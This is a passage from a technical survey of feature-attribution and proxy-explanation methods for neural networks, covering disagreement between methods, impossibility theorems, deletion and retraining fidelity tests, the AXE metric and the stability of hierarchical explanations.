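Rank agreement counts only the features that also have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user.

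They applied these measures to six methods on tables, news texts and photographs. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues' framework predicts this pattern, because the first pair adds noise to the input and the second scales it. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 10 ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

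On news texts, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but the measure is very strict because it counts a shared word only if both methods give it the same rank. If two lists are identical except that one has an extra word at the top, every later word moves down a place, so the lists share 10 of their top 11 words but have a rank agreement of 0.

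Other scores look better than they are. COMPAS has only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The size of the image areas being scored may explain much of this difference, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored a few large regions while the gradient methods scored individual pixels.

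In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched intuition. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that make the network look sensible, so it makes a flawed network harder to detect.

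According to the paper's introduction, 86% of responses showed either arbitrary heuristics or no way of resolving disagreements. Of the 14 participants behind that figure, all of whom had met the problem at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but none of the answers suggests that an accepted procedure existed in 2022.

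### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Sometimes a method cannot answer the user's question at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The first property is completeness, which means that the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on a set of reference inputs:

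$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

The second is linearity. If the network only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly will raise the output. The instance is x = 1, the reference value is 0, and the network is one of these two:

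$$f_a(x) = x, \qquad f_b(x) = 1.5x - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$$

Both networks output 0 at the reference value and 1 at the instance, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. The user therefore can't tell from the score which network they have, even though near the instance $f_a$ has a slope of 1 and $f_b$ has a slope of −1.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. They treat the user's decision as a statistical test. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting a hypothesis about the network, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. Any test based only on the feature's score satisfies

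$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin toss does equally well. This covers recourse, where someone asks in which direction to change a feature, and the detection of spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The result also extends to groups of features. It requires some reference inputs to lie outside the range the user is asking about, and a class of networks flexible enough to behave in any of the relevant ways near the instance and to bend elsewhere. ReLU networks are flexible enough.

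The guarantee fails for the worst-case function in the class, but ordinary training may rarely produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on 20 instances per network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. In the image tests a feature was a single pixel, so the poor results are only weak evidence about larger patches.

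*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises this theorem as showing that linear explanations can't capture functions with many linear pieces. It contrasts the theorem with its own result, which holds for very simple functions of correlated features. This summary is misleading, because the functions in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues are also simple, and $f_b$ above has only two pieces. The paper also proves a more useful, positive result for explanations that score groups of features.

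Bilodeau and colleagues describe several ways around their theorem. If the network is linear, all the methods work. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, the user can run the network on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

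*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much further an explanation narrows down the possible functions than the prediction alone does. Common explanations add nothing if the function could be anything. They become informative if the user already knows the function is simple or changes slowly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated group, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the next. This is a problem if an explanation has to hold after retraining, but it doesn't prevent an accurate explanation of one fixed network.

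These results affect clustering trees less directly, partly because build-up and occlusion scores are not complete. For "not very good", the single-word build-up scores add up to 1 and the occlusion scores to −10, while the output is −3. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues also needs features with more than a few possible values, but a word is either present or absent. One extra run of the network shows the effect of deleting a particular word. Even a complete score can mislead about this effect. The Shapley value of "good" in this phrase is +0.5, yet deleting "good" raises the output from −3 to −1.

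### Responses to disagreement

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, want researchers to start with the question an explanation should answer. They regard an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, just as a mean summarises a dataset. A statistic can be interpreted only if it formalises an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation meets this standard because it shows what would have to change to get a different prediction.

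In their view, most feature scores don't meet it. Mathematicians became confident that they had captured the idea of computability when several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent. Feature-scoring methods are all meant to measure which features are "important", but their results differ, so they can't all be formalising the same idea.

That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that each method lacks a meaning. The mean and median of a set of incomes also differ, yet Bordt and colleagues use them as examples of well-understood statistics. An occlusion score is equally clear, since it measures how much the output falls when part of the input is hidden, and the confusion starts when a researcher labels that number "importance".

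*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares local proxies with scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which are useful only to people who know where they break down. It also shows how the choice of reference value can change the question unnoticed. Replacing image regions with grey makes pixels that were already grey seem to have no effect, while blurring the regions makes the network seem to ignore colour. The paper adds that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. "Why positive?" may mean "why positive and not negative?" or "why so strongly positive?", and these can have different answers.

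A second response is to let an algorithm choose the neighbourhood. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *MASALA*, do this in three steps:

1. For each feature, divide the training data into ranges where the model's predictions follow a roughly straight line.
2. Find the range that contains the instance for every feature, and collect the training examples that fall into all the same ranges.
3. Fit a linear proxy to the model's predictions for those examples.

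The MASALA paper compares its method with LIME and with CHILLI, a variant of LIME that generates more realistic inputs. On data about the remaining life of aircraft engines, MASALA's average error was 35.9, compared with 60.5 for the best version of CHILLI and 67.0 for the best version of LIME. On weather data from Heathrow Airport, MASALA's error was 0.50, while LIME and CHILLI both reached 0.0 with narrow neighbourhoods. The abstract's claim that MASALA is more faithful than existing methods therefore holds for only one of the two datasets.

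The errors are also hard to interpret, because Anwar and colleagues compare the proxy with the model only at the instance itself. A constant proxy that matched the model's output there would have zero error, even if the model's output varied nearby. They distrust the usual fidelity score because each method defines its own neighbourhood, but their replacement doesn't test whether a neighbourhood is suitable. MASALA gives identical results each time, which is an advantage over LIME, but a procedure that always returned the same wrong weights would be just as consistent. MASALA still needs a distance threshold for its first step.

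Even a perfect adaptive neighbourhood would solve only part of the problem. For the ReLU at x = 0.5, the natural linear region is everything above 0, which gives a slope of 1. That slope is accurate for small changes in x, but the user can't learn from it that the output stops falling once x decreases to 0.

Another response is to combine explanations. Averaging the two ReLU lines gives a line with a slope of 0.84, which has a larger error on each neighbourhood than the best line there. But on an equal mixture of the two neighbourhoods, its mean squared error is 0.072, slightly better than the 0.078 and 0.141 of the original lines. Averaging can therefore be reasonable if the question covers both neighbourhoods. It fails when the scores mean different things. In "not very good", the build-up score of "good" is 2 and its occlusion score is −2, so averaging them to 0 makes the word appear to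 have no effect. A majority vote is no safer, because it would count SmoothGrad and the gradient as two votes for almost the same approximation.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the network's training. This may be useful for a new system, but it can't show which explanation of an existing network was right, because it produces a different network.

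Finally, a developer could avoid proxies by using a model that people can read directly. Bordt and colleagues discuss generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The curves show exactly how the prediction would change if one feature changed. They don't show whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use, which requires a fairness measure computed on suitable data. An additive model with one curve per word couldn't represent "not" reversing "good". Readable models can still have competing explanations, since even $f(x) = 3x$ was explained by both 3 and 6.

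Stating the question is the only one of these responses that the others can't replace. An adaptive neighbourhood, an average or a readable model may each answer a question well, but no one can tell whether the answer is good without knowing the question. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) covers part of this when it recommends defining a local proxy's neighbourhood, reporting how well the proxy fits and checking whether the result is stable.

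### One request, three criteria

The question "Why did the network call this review positive?" is too vague to test. Suppose the review is "funny and moving" and its two adjectives are the features. The network calls a text positive if its logit is above 0, and padding tokens replace missing adjectives. The logits below are invented.

| Adjectives present | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | −1 |
| funny | 2 |
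| moving | 2 |
| funny, moving | 2.5 |

An editor deciding whether to cut one word from a review might ask which adjective the network's prediction depends on. A suitable criterion requires the proxy to predict the logit to within 0.1 for the full review and for each version with one adjective removed.

A developer who worries that the network reacts too strongly to single words could ask which adjective is enough by itself. The proxy must then predict the logit to within 0.1 when one adjective is present and when both are missing.

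An analyst might want to know how much each adjective contributes on average across all four versions. If the versions are equally common in the texts the analyst cares about, the criterion could be a mean squared error below 0.5 over the four logits.

The next three proxies give each adjective a single weight. The occlusion proxy starts from the full review and subtracts 0.5 for each missing adjective. The build-up proxy starts from the blank text and adds 3 for each adjective present. The least-squares proxy starts at −0.375 and adds 1.75 for each adjective present.

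| Proxy | Editor: largest error | Developer: largest error | Analyst: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, weight 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| Build-up, weight 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Least squares, weight 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each proxy passes one criterion and fails the other two. The editor learns that cutting either adjective makes little difference, and the developer learns that either adjective is enough to make the review positive. Both are right about the same network, even though one's proxy gives "funny" six times the weight that the other's does.

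A clustering tree could pass all three tests if its maker added a rule for turning its scores into predictions. With build-up scores, the rule could start from the blank text's logit and add the score of the largest group whose words are all present. The tree has nodes for "funny", "moving" and the pair, so it would reproduce all four logits exactly. This works only because a tree over two features has a node for every group. The tree [not [very good]] has no node for "not good", and adding the two words' scores gives 1, while the network outputs −2.

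## Measuring how closely a proxy matches the network

If a proxy outputs predictions, researchers can measure its fidelity directly. A clustering tree gives only scores, so researchers usually test them less directly, by deleting the highest-ranked words and measuring how far the network's prediction falls.

### Disagreement and skill

The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 or 0). When the network and the proxy both output probabilities, their squared disagreement on a neighbourhood $\mu$, the fidelity loss $D_\mu(g, f)$ defined earlier, is the extra penalty expected from using the proxy's forecast if the network's is right. Suppose the network gives a class a probability of 0.8 and the proxy gives it 0.6. If the class were correct 80% of the time, the network's expected penalty would be 0.16 and the proxy's 0.20. The difference,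 0.04, equals $(0.8 - 0.6)^2$.

A disagreement of 0.05 may be good or bad, depending on how much the network's output varies. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Christopher Burger proposes comparing the proxy with a simple reference predictor $r$, such as a constant:

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g; r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g, f)}{D_\mu(r, f)}$$

A Target-Model Skill of 1 means the proxy matches the network exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse.

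We can compare the flatter of the two ReLU lines, which has a slope of 0.68, with a constant reference of 0.78, the network's average output on the wide neighbourhood. On that neighbourhood, the constant has an error of 0.692 and the line has an error of 0.069, so the line's skill is 0.90. On inputs from 0 to 1, the constant's error is 0.162 and the line's is 0.087, so the line's skill is only 0.46. When the reference is the average output on the neighbourhood being tested, skill is the share of the output's variation that the proxy reproduces. Butler and colleagues scored ProxySPEX this way.

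### Three experiments on local proxies

In one experiment, Burger trained a small network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points and chose 50 instances where the network's predicted probability was close to 0.5. For each instance, Burger fitted a logistic proxy to 3,000 variants made with Gaussian noise and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The reference was the network's average output on the variants used for fitting.

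| Distance from the instance | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall error is half the error near the instance because so few test points lie near it. At the instance itself, the proxy's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Adding features makes nearby points even rarer: with ten features and the same noise in each, only one or two points in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the instance. Burger's instances all lie on the boundary between the classes, so the gap may be smaller for the network's confident predictions.

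In another experiment, Burger checked whether the variants were possible by adding Gaussian noise to five numerical features of census records, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Independent noise produced impossible values in 72.9% of variants, and noise that preserved the correlations between features did so in 73.2%. Most of these values were negative capital gains or losses. For a person with neither, each value has an even chance of becoming negative, so at least one does in 75% of variants. The high rate therefore depends mainly on these two features. LIME's sampler produced impossible values in only 0.2% of variants when tested on six features that didn't include capital gains or losses.

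Preserving correlations did reduce the number of variants that are possible but unusual. In breast-cancer data, a tumour's mean radius and mean perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise made 66% of variants unusual by Burger's measure, compared with 12% when the noise preserved the correlation. Unrealistic variants mean that a proxy is partly fitted to inputs that may never occur, though they don't prove that it is inaccurate.

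The remaining experiment used 250 predictions by a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on census data. Burger fitted each linear proxy to 1,500 samples drawn from the 150 most similar people, then refitted it after changing the samples. Shuffling a feature's column keeps its values but breaks their relation to the other features.

| Change to the samples | Top feature changed | Squared error on real neighbours |
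|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.00642 |
| New random draw | 8.0% | 0.00642 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.00641 |
| Categorical features shuffled | 17.6% | 0.00658 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.00656 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.01718 |

A redraw without shuffling changed the top feature in 8% of cases, so sampling noise may cause much of the change seen after shuffling. Some of the changes may also be near ties, where a small shift in the weights reverses the order. But the experiment shows that proxies can have almost the same error and still rank different features first. For example, if two features always have equal values in the data, a proxy that puts all the weight on one has exactly the same error as a proxy that puts it on the other. Finding out which one the model uses requires inputs where the two features differ.

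### Deletion tests for scores without predictions

Burger notes that methods which output only scores may need other measures of fidelity. For HEDGE, Chen and colleagues used two deletion tests. The first is called AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve":

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the number of texts, $\hat y$ is the class that the network predicts for the text $x_i$, and $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is the text without its $k$% highest-scoring words. A larger fall in probability is better. The other test replaces the words with padding tokens and averages the logarithm of a ratio:

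$$\text{Log-odds}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})}{p(\hat y \mid x_i)}$$

Lower values are better on this one.

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", but the version used by Chen and colleagues measures a single point on that curve. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for the average fall in the network's output over all steps, as features are removed one by one. The two versions can rank explanations differently.

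"Not very good" is short enough to test by hand. The network classifies it as negative, so the scores for "negative" are the earlier scores with their signs reversed. Build-up ranks the words in the order "not", "very", "good", while occlusion ranks them "not", "good", "very". The output for "negative" starts at 3.

| Ranking | Fall after one word | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
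| Build-up | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5.00 |
| Occlusion | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4.33 |

Both rankings put "not" first. Deleting it leaves "very good" and an output of −4. If the output is a logit, the probability of "negative" drops from 95.3% to 1.8%. After this one deletion, Chen and colleagues' AOPC is then 0.935 and their log-odds score is −3.97. The name "log-odds" is misleading, because the log-odds actually change by −7.

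### The HEDGE results

The table shows AOPC with 20% of the words deleted, for single sentences from film reviews and for full reviews. Sampled Shapley estimates each word's Shapley value from random orderings.

| Method | LSTM, sentences | LSTM, reviews | BERT, sentences | BERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.630 | 0.464 | 0.335 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.384 | 0.495 | – | – |
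| LIME | 0.444 | 0.764 | 0.134 | 0.060 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.450 | 0.757 | 0.462 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.783 | 0.479 | 0.411 |

HEDGE also came first on log-odds, and on both measures for a convolutional network. Most of its leads are small. These results support HEDGE's formula for scoring words but not its tree, which the tests don't use.

Leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to single words, did surprisingly well for such a simple method, and beat HEDGE when few words were deleted. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because it picks keywords in a way that matches the test. Leave-one-out ranks first the word whose removal lowers the prediction most, so no other ranking can beat it when the test deletes one word, provided the test removes words in the same way. The advantage can disappear when the test deletes more words, as it did at the second step for "not very good".

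Other tests also favor certain methods by design. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method that zeroes features directly should in theory be the upper bound on a deletion test. Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to satisfy this condition pass trivially.

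Chen and colleagues concluded from LIME's very low scores for BERT that LIME isn't fully capable of interpreting such a deep network. A later comparison by Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, contradicts this. They also deleted 20% of the words from film-review sentences classified by BERT, and the probability fell by 0.497 with LIME and 0.441 with HEDGE. HEDGE's result is close to its original one, but LIME's is almost four times its original one, probably because the two groups ran LIME differently. Averaged over two tasks and two ways of removing words, LIME scored 56.2, HEDGE 54.7, leave-one-out 52.5 and ACD 47.9 (in percentage points).

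Ju and colleagues also made the deletion test depend on the tree. They divided each group's score equally among its words, removed the highest-scoring groups, and deleted the same number of words for every method. When a group had more words than they needed, they chose among its words by individual score. Their own trees, which can join words that aren't neighbours, scored 62.8. When they merged groups at random, the trees did slightly better than word scores at some deletion levels on film reviews, and no better on a task about whether one sentence implies another. Allowing only neighbours to merge gave better results than random merging, but worse than merging without that restriction. This is evidence that the choice of groups matters, but it is not entirely neutral, because Ju and colleagues use word deletion both to find their groups and to test them.

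### The cohesion score

The shuffling test that Chen and colleagues used to compare HEDGE with ACD is called the cohesion score:

$$\text{Cohesion} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\bigl[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \bar x_i^{(q)})\bigr]$$

where $\bar x_i^{(q)}$ is the text with the words of its highest-scoring span scattered at random, and $Q = 100$. With BERT, HEDGE's spans scored 0.124 on sentences and 0.103 on full reviews, much higher than with the LSTM.

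The score measures sensitivity to word order, which is different from interaction. A network that ignores word order could still have a strong interaction between "not" and "good", treating them as negative whenever both appear, but its cohesion score would be zero for every span. The test also covers only one node of each tree, so the other groups could be arbitrary without affecting the result.

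### Comparing scores across networks

The AOPC for HEDGE on full reviews is 0.783 with the LSTM and 0.411 with BERT, but this doesn't mean that HEDGE explains BERT less well. Edin and colleagues show why with two linear functions of four features, all equal to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct ranking for each is from largest weight to smallest, and deleting the features in that order lowers the output by an average of 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The second function scores higher because it depends mostly on one feature.

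They therefore find the lowest and highest possible AOPC for each network and input, and rescale the score:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

For "not very good", the six possible orders give averages between 2 and 5, so the build-up ranking gets 1 and the occlusion ranking gets 0.78. An exact search is practical only for short texts. Twelve words have 479 million orders, although those involve only 4,096 different sets of deleted words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use an approximate search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. The rescaling makes scores from different networks easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether deletion is a fair test.

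### The objection to deletion

Deleting words or pixels creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the first network's accuracy fell largely because it had not been trained on such images.

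In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that, for a fixed network, replacing the features caused the fall, but they raise a stronger objection. Suppose that BERT learns to classify single words, and a test replaces a word with a mask token. BERT never saw the mask during this training, so its output for the mask depends largely on its random starting weights and other arbitrary settings. The score therefore partly reflects these settings, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data.

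The choice of reference value also affects which method scores best, as the way of altering features did in Han and colleagues' life-expectancy tests. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found this for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs. They also prove that it can happen even for a linear network. When features are set to zero, gradient times input and occlusion are among the optimal methods, but when uniform noise is added, the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Suppose the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, but adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output three times as much for $x_1$.

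None of the tested reference values both removed the information and kept the photographs realistic. The opposite test, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from unrealistic images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises explanations for the deletion and insertion curves themselves, evaluates them with two kinds of perturbation because the scores are so sensitive to the kind used.

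### Retraining and its weaknesses

Hooker and colleagues propose a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replace the top share with the average colour, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. They first tried this on synthetic data with 16 features, of which 4 were informative. Even the worst possible ranking made accuracy fall quickly without retraining, but when they retrained, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

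On photographs, several common methods did no better than a random ranking by this measure. But ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network recognises horses only by a watermark. If an explanation correctly highlights the watermark, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

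A retrained network can also learn the answer from the position of the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. They reduce the leak by filling holes with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus some noise, and they find that retraining then makes little difference.

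The shape of the deleted area causes another bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph at random. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted one rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the network. They then applied a Gaussian blur to the heat maps of existing methods. Blurring can't add information about the network either, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score from Rong and colleagues' method in 78 of 81.

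A less drastic remedy is to train the network on inputs with missing features. Hase and colleagues add randomly masked copies of the texts during training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. This works if the network is still being trained. For a finished network, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy on randomly masked inputs, then never deletes a larger share of the features in the test than was masked in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning masks don't depend on any explanation, so the copy can't learn from them which features an explanation selected. But the test still measures the fine-tuned copy, which may not rely on the same features as the original.

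### Scoring explanations on real examples

AXE, by Rawal and colleagues, avoids altered inputs entirely. It tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the network's output from similar cases:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ most similar examples in the dataset.
3. Guess the network's class for the instance from its classes for those examples.
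4. Repeat this for every instance and count how often the guess is right.

As written, the algorithm allows the instance to count as its own neighbour. An implementation should exclude it, because otherwise the guess would be correct almost automatically when $k = 1$.

Three principles motivate the design: the best explanation should be able to differ between instances, it should depend on the network, and its score shouldn't change with the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Deletion tests violate the third principle, and comparisons with a fixed "correct" explanation violate at least one of the first two.

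In a synthetic example, four clusters of points lie at the corners of a square, and the network uses only the horizontal position. If an explanation lists this feature as the important one, AXE finds neighbours of the same class, and the explanation scores about 1. If it lists the vertical position instead, AXE finds an even mix of classes, and the score is about 0.5. Rawal and colleagues compare this with PGI, which slightly alters the top features and measures the change in output. PGI gives both explanations a score of 0 unless the alterations are large enough to cross the boundary between the classes, and alterations that large make many of the points unrealistic.

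For the diabetes patient whose explanations disagreed, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. These scores used five neighbours, so a difference of 0.2 appears to reflect a single neighbour, which makes the scores weak evidence about one patient.

The main experiment used networks designed to mislead LIME and SHAP. Each network based its decisions about real people on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations attributed its decisions to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues checked whether each measure scored explanations that named the protected attribute above those that named a harmless feature. AXE did so in all ten tests. PGI failed in three, and PGU, which alters the least important features instead, failed in seven.

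This was an easy test for AXE because the protected attribute almost completely determined the network's output. The decoys still scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so a score in that range can mean very little. Reporting AXE's improvement over a guess that ignores the explanation, as Target-Model Skill does for proxies, would make the scores easier to interpret.

AXE also can't distinguish a feature the network uses from one that merely accompanies it. If postcode and race matched perfectly in the data, an explanation that named postcode would score as well as one that named race. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) recommends AXE for choosing among networks that make similar predictions in different ways. It can help where their predictions differ, but it uses only the networks' predictions on the dataset, so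 if two networks agree on every example, any given explanation gets the same score for both.

Rawal and colleagues limit AXE to tabular data and networks with two classes. It would be awkward to use on a clustering tree because few other reviews may contain the same long phrase. AXE also uses the sizes of the feature scores only to choose the top features and ignores their signs, so every colour in a tree could be reversed without lowering the tree's AXE score.

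### Turning a clustering tree into a predictor

To measure a tree's fidelity directly, its maker has to add a rule that gives an output for every input in the neighbourhood. Rawal and colleagues write such a rule for ordinary feature scores:

$$\hat c(z) = f(x) + I \cdot (z - x)$$

where $x$ is the instance, $z$ is an altered input and $I$ is the list of scores. The rule starts from the network's output at the instance and adjusts it for each feature that changed. If the features are words, it subtracts the score of every missing word.

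A tree can do the same with groups. For build-up scores, the rule is to add the scores of the largest complete groups to the output for a blank text, as with "funny and moving". For occlusion scores, the rule is to subtract the scores of the largest completely missing groups from the output for the full text. The table shows the results of applying these rules to all eight deletion patterns of "not very good". The reference is the average output, −0.125.

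| Proxy | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up, [not [very good]] | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| Build-up, [[not very] good] | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| Build-up, [very [not good]] | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion, [not [very good]] | 5.63 | −0.29 |
| Occlusion, [[not very] good] | 4.63 | −0.06 |
| Best linear proxy | 1.56 | 0.64 |

The occlusion trees do worse than a constant here, but they are exact for the full phrase and whenever one word is missing. Someone who measured fidelity only on those inputs could truthfully report that it was perfect. The most accurate build-up tree joins "not" and "good", and neither ACD nor HEDGE can build that tree.

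A tree is supposed to improve on word scores, so a constant is too easy a reference. With the linear proxy as the reference, the skill of [not [very good]] falls to 0.28, and the skill of [[not very] good] is −0.04. The second tree's extra group doesn't make it more accurate than the linear proxy, which uses one weight per word.

Even these results overstate how closely the trees match the network, because each build-up tree already contains the network's outputs for six of the eight patterns, counting the blank text. Only the other two patterns test it. A twenty-word sentence would be a much harder test. Its tree would contain 40 of about a million outputs, and the maker could score the tree on a random sample of the rest.

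ACD would need a different rule, because its contextual decomposition scores don't have to match the network's output for any altered input. For example, $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5 in the four-input function, but the network outputs 0 when only $x_1$ is present. The maker could fit a rule to the outputs for some deletion patterns and test it on others.

These rules cover only deletions. To predict the output for "not very funny", a tree for "not very good" needs a score for "funny". Running the network on "funny" would give that score, but a proxy that needs the network for every new word can't replace the network on reworded texts.

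## Testing proxies by stability, controls, planted answers and intervention

Researchers can find some faults in a proxy without measuring its fidelity or agreeing on a full success criterion. They can do this by making small changes to the input, randomising the network, explaining a function whose structure they already know, or altering the network in a way that should matter if the proxy is right. A proxy that passes these tests may still be wrong.

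### Stability

An adversarial attack alters an input slightly to change the network's prediction. Singh and colleagues used five such attacks to test the stability of ACD's trees for MNIST handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels of each image by the order in which ACD added them to the tree, did the same for the attacked image, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. An ACD tree explains the score of one class, so they made this comparison for both the original prediction and the new one, and averaged the results. As a baseline, they ran the same clustering algorithm with occlusion scores. Each figure in the table is an average over 100 predictions.

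| Attack | ACD | Same algorithm with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| FGSM | 0.590 | 0.131 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |

In one example, DeepFool changed the prediction from 0 to 6, but the tree for class 0 stayed much the same. Singh and colleagues conclude that ACD's hierarchy captures fundamental features of an image and is largely immune to spurious noise. But this noise changed the prediction, and someone who wants to know why the network now predicts 6 needs an explanation that shows what changed.

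An unchanged merge order may be correct, since the network may still treat the same strokes as the best evidence for 0 while finding more evidence for 6. The change should then appear in the group scores, which the correlation doesn't measure. A follow-up test could undo the attack only in the patch whose score changed most and check whether the prediction returns to 0. If restoring an equally large patch elsewhere works just as well, the tree hasn't located the change.

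The low correlations for occlusion are also ambiguous. Blanking one pixel of a digit usually changes the output very little, so many of the scores may be almost tied. If the two best merges have gains of 0.50 and 0.49, a change of 0.02 in the output can reverse their order, which may change every later merge. A tree built from such close gains is unreliable even if each score is accurate.

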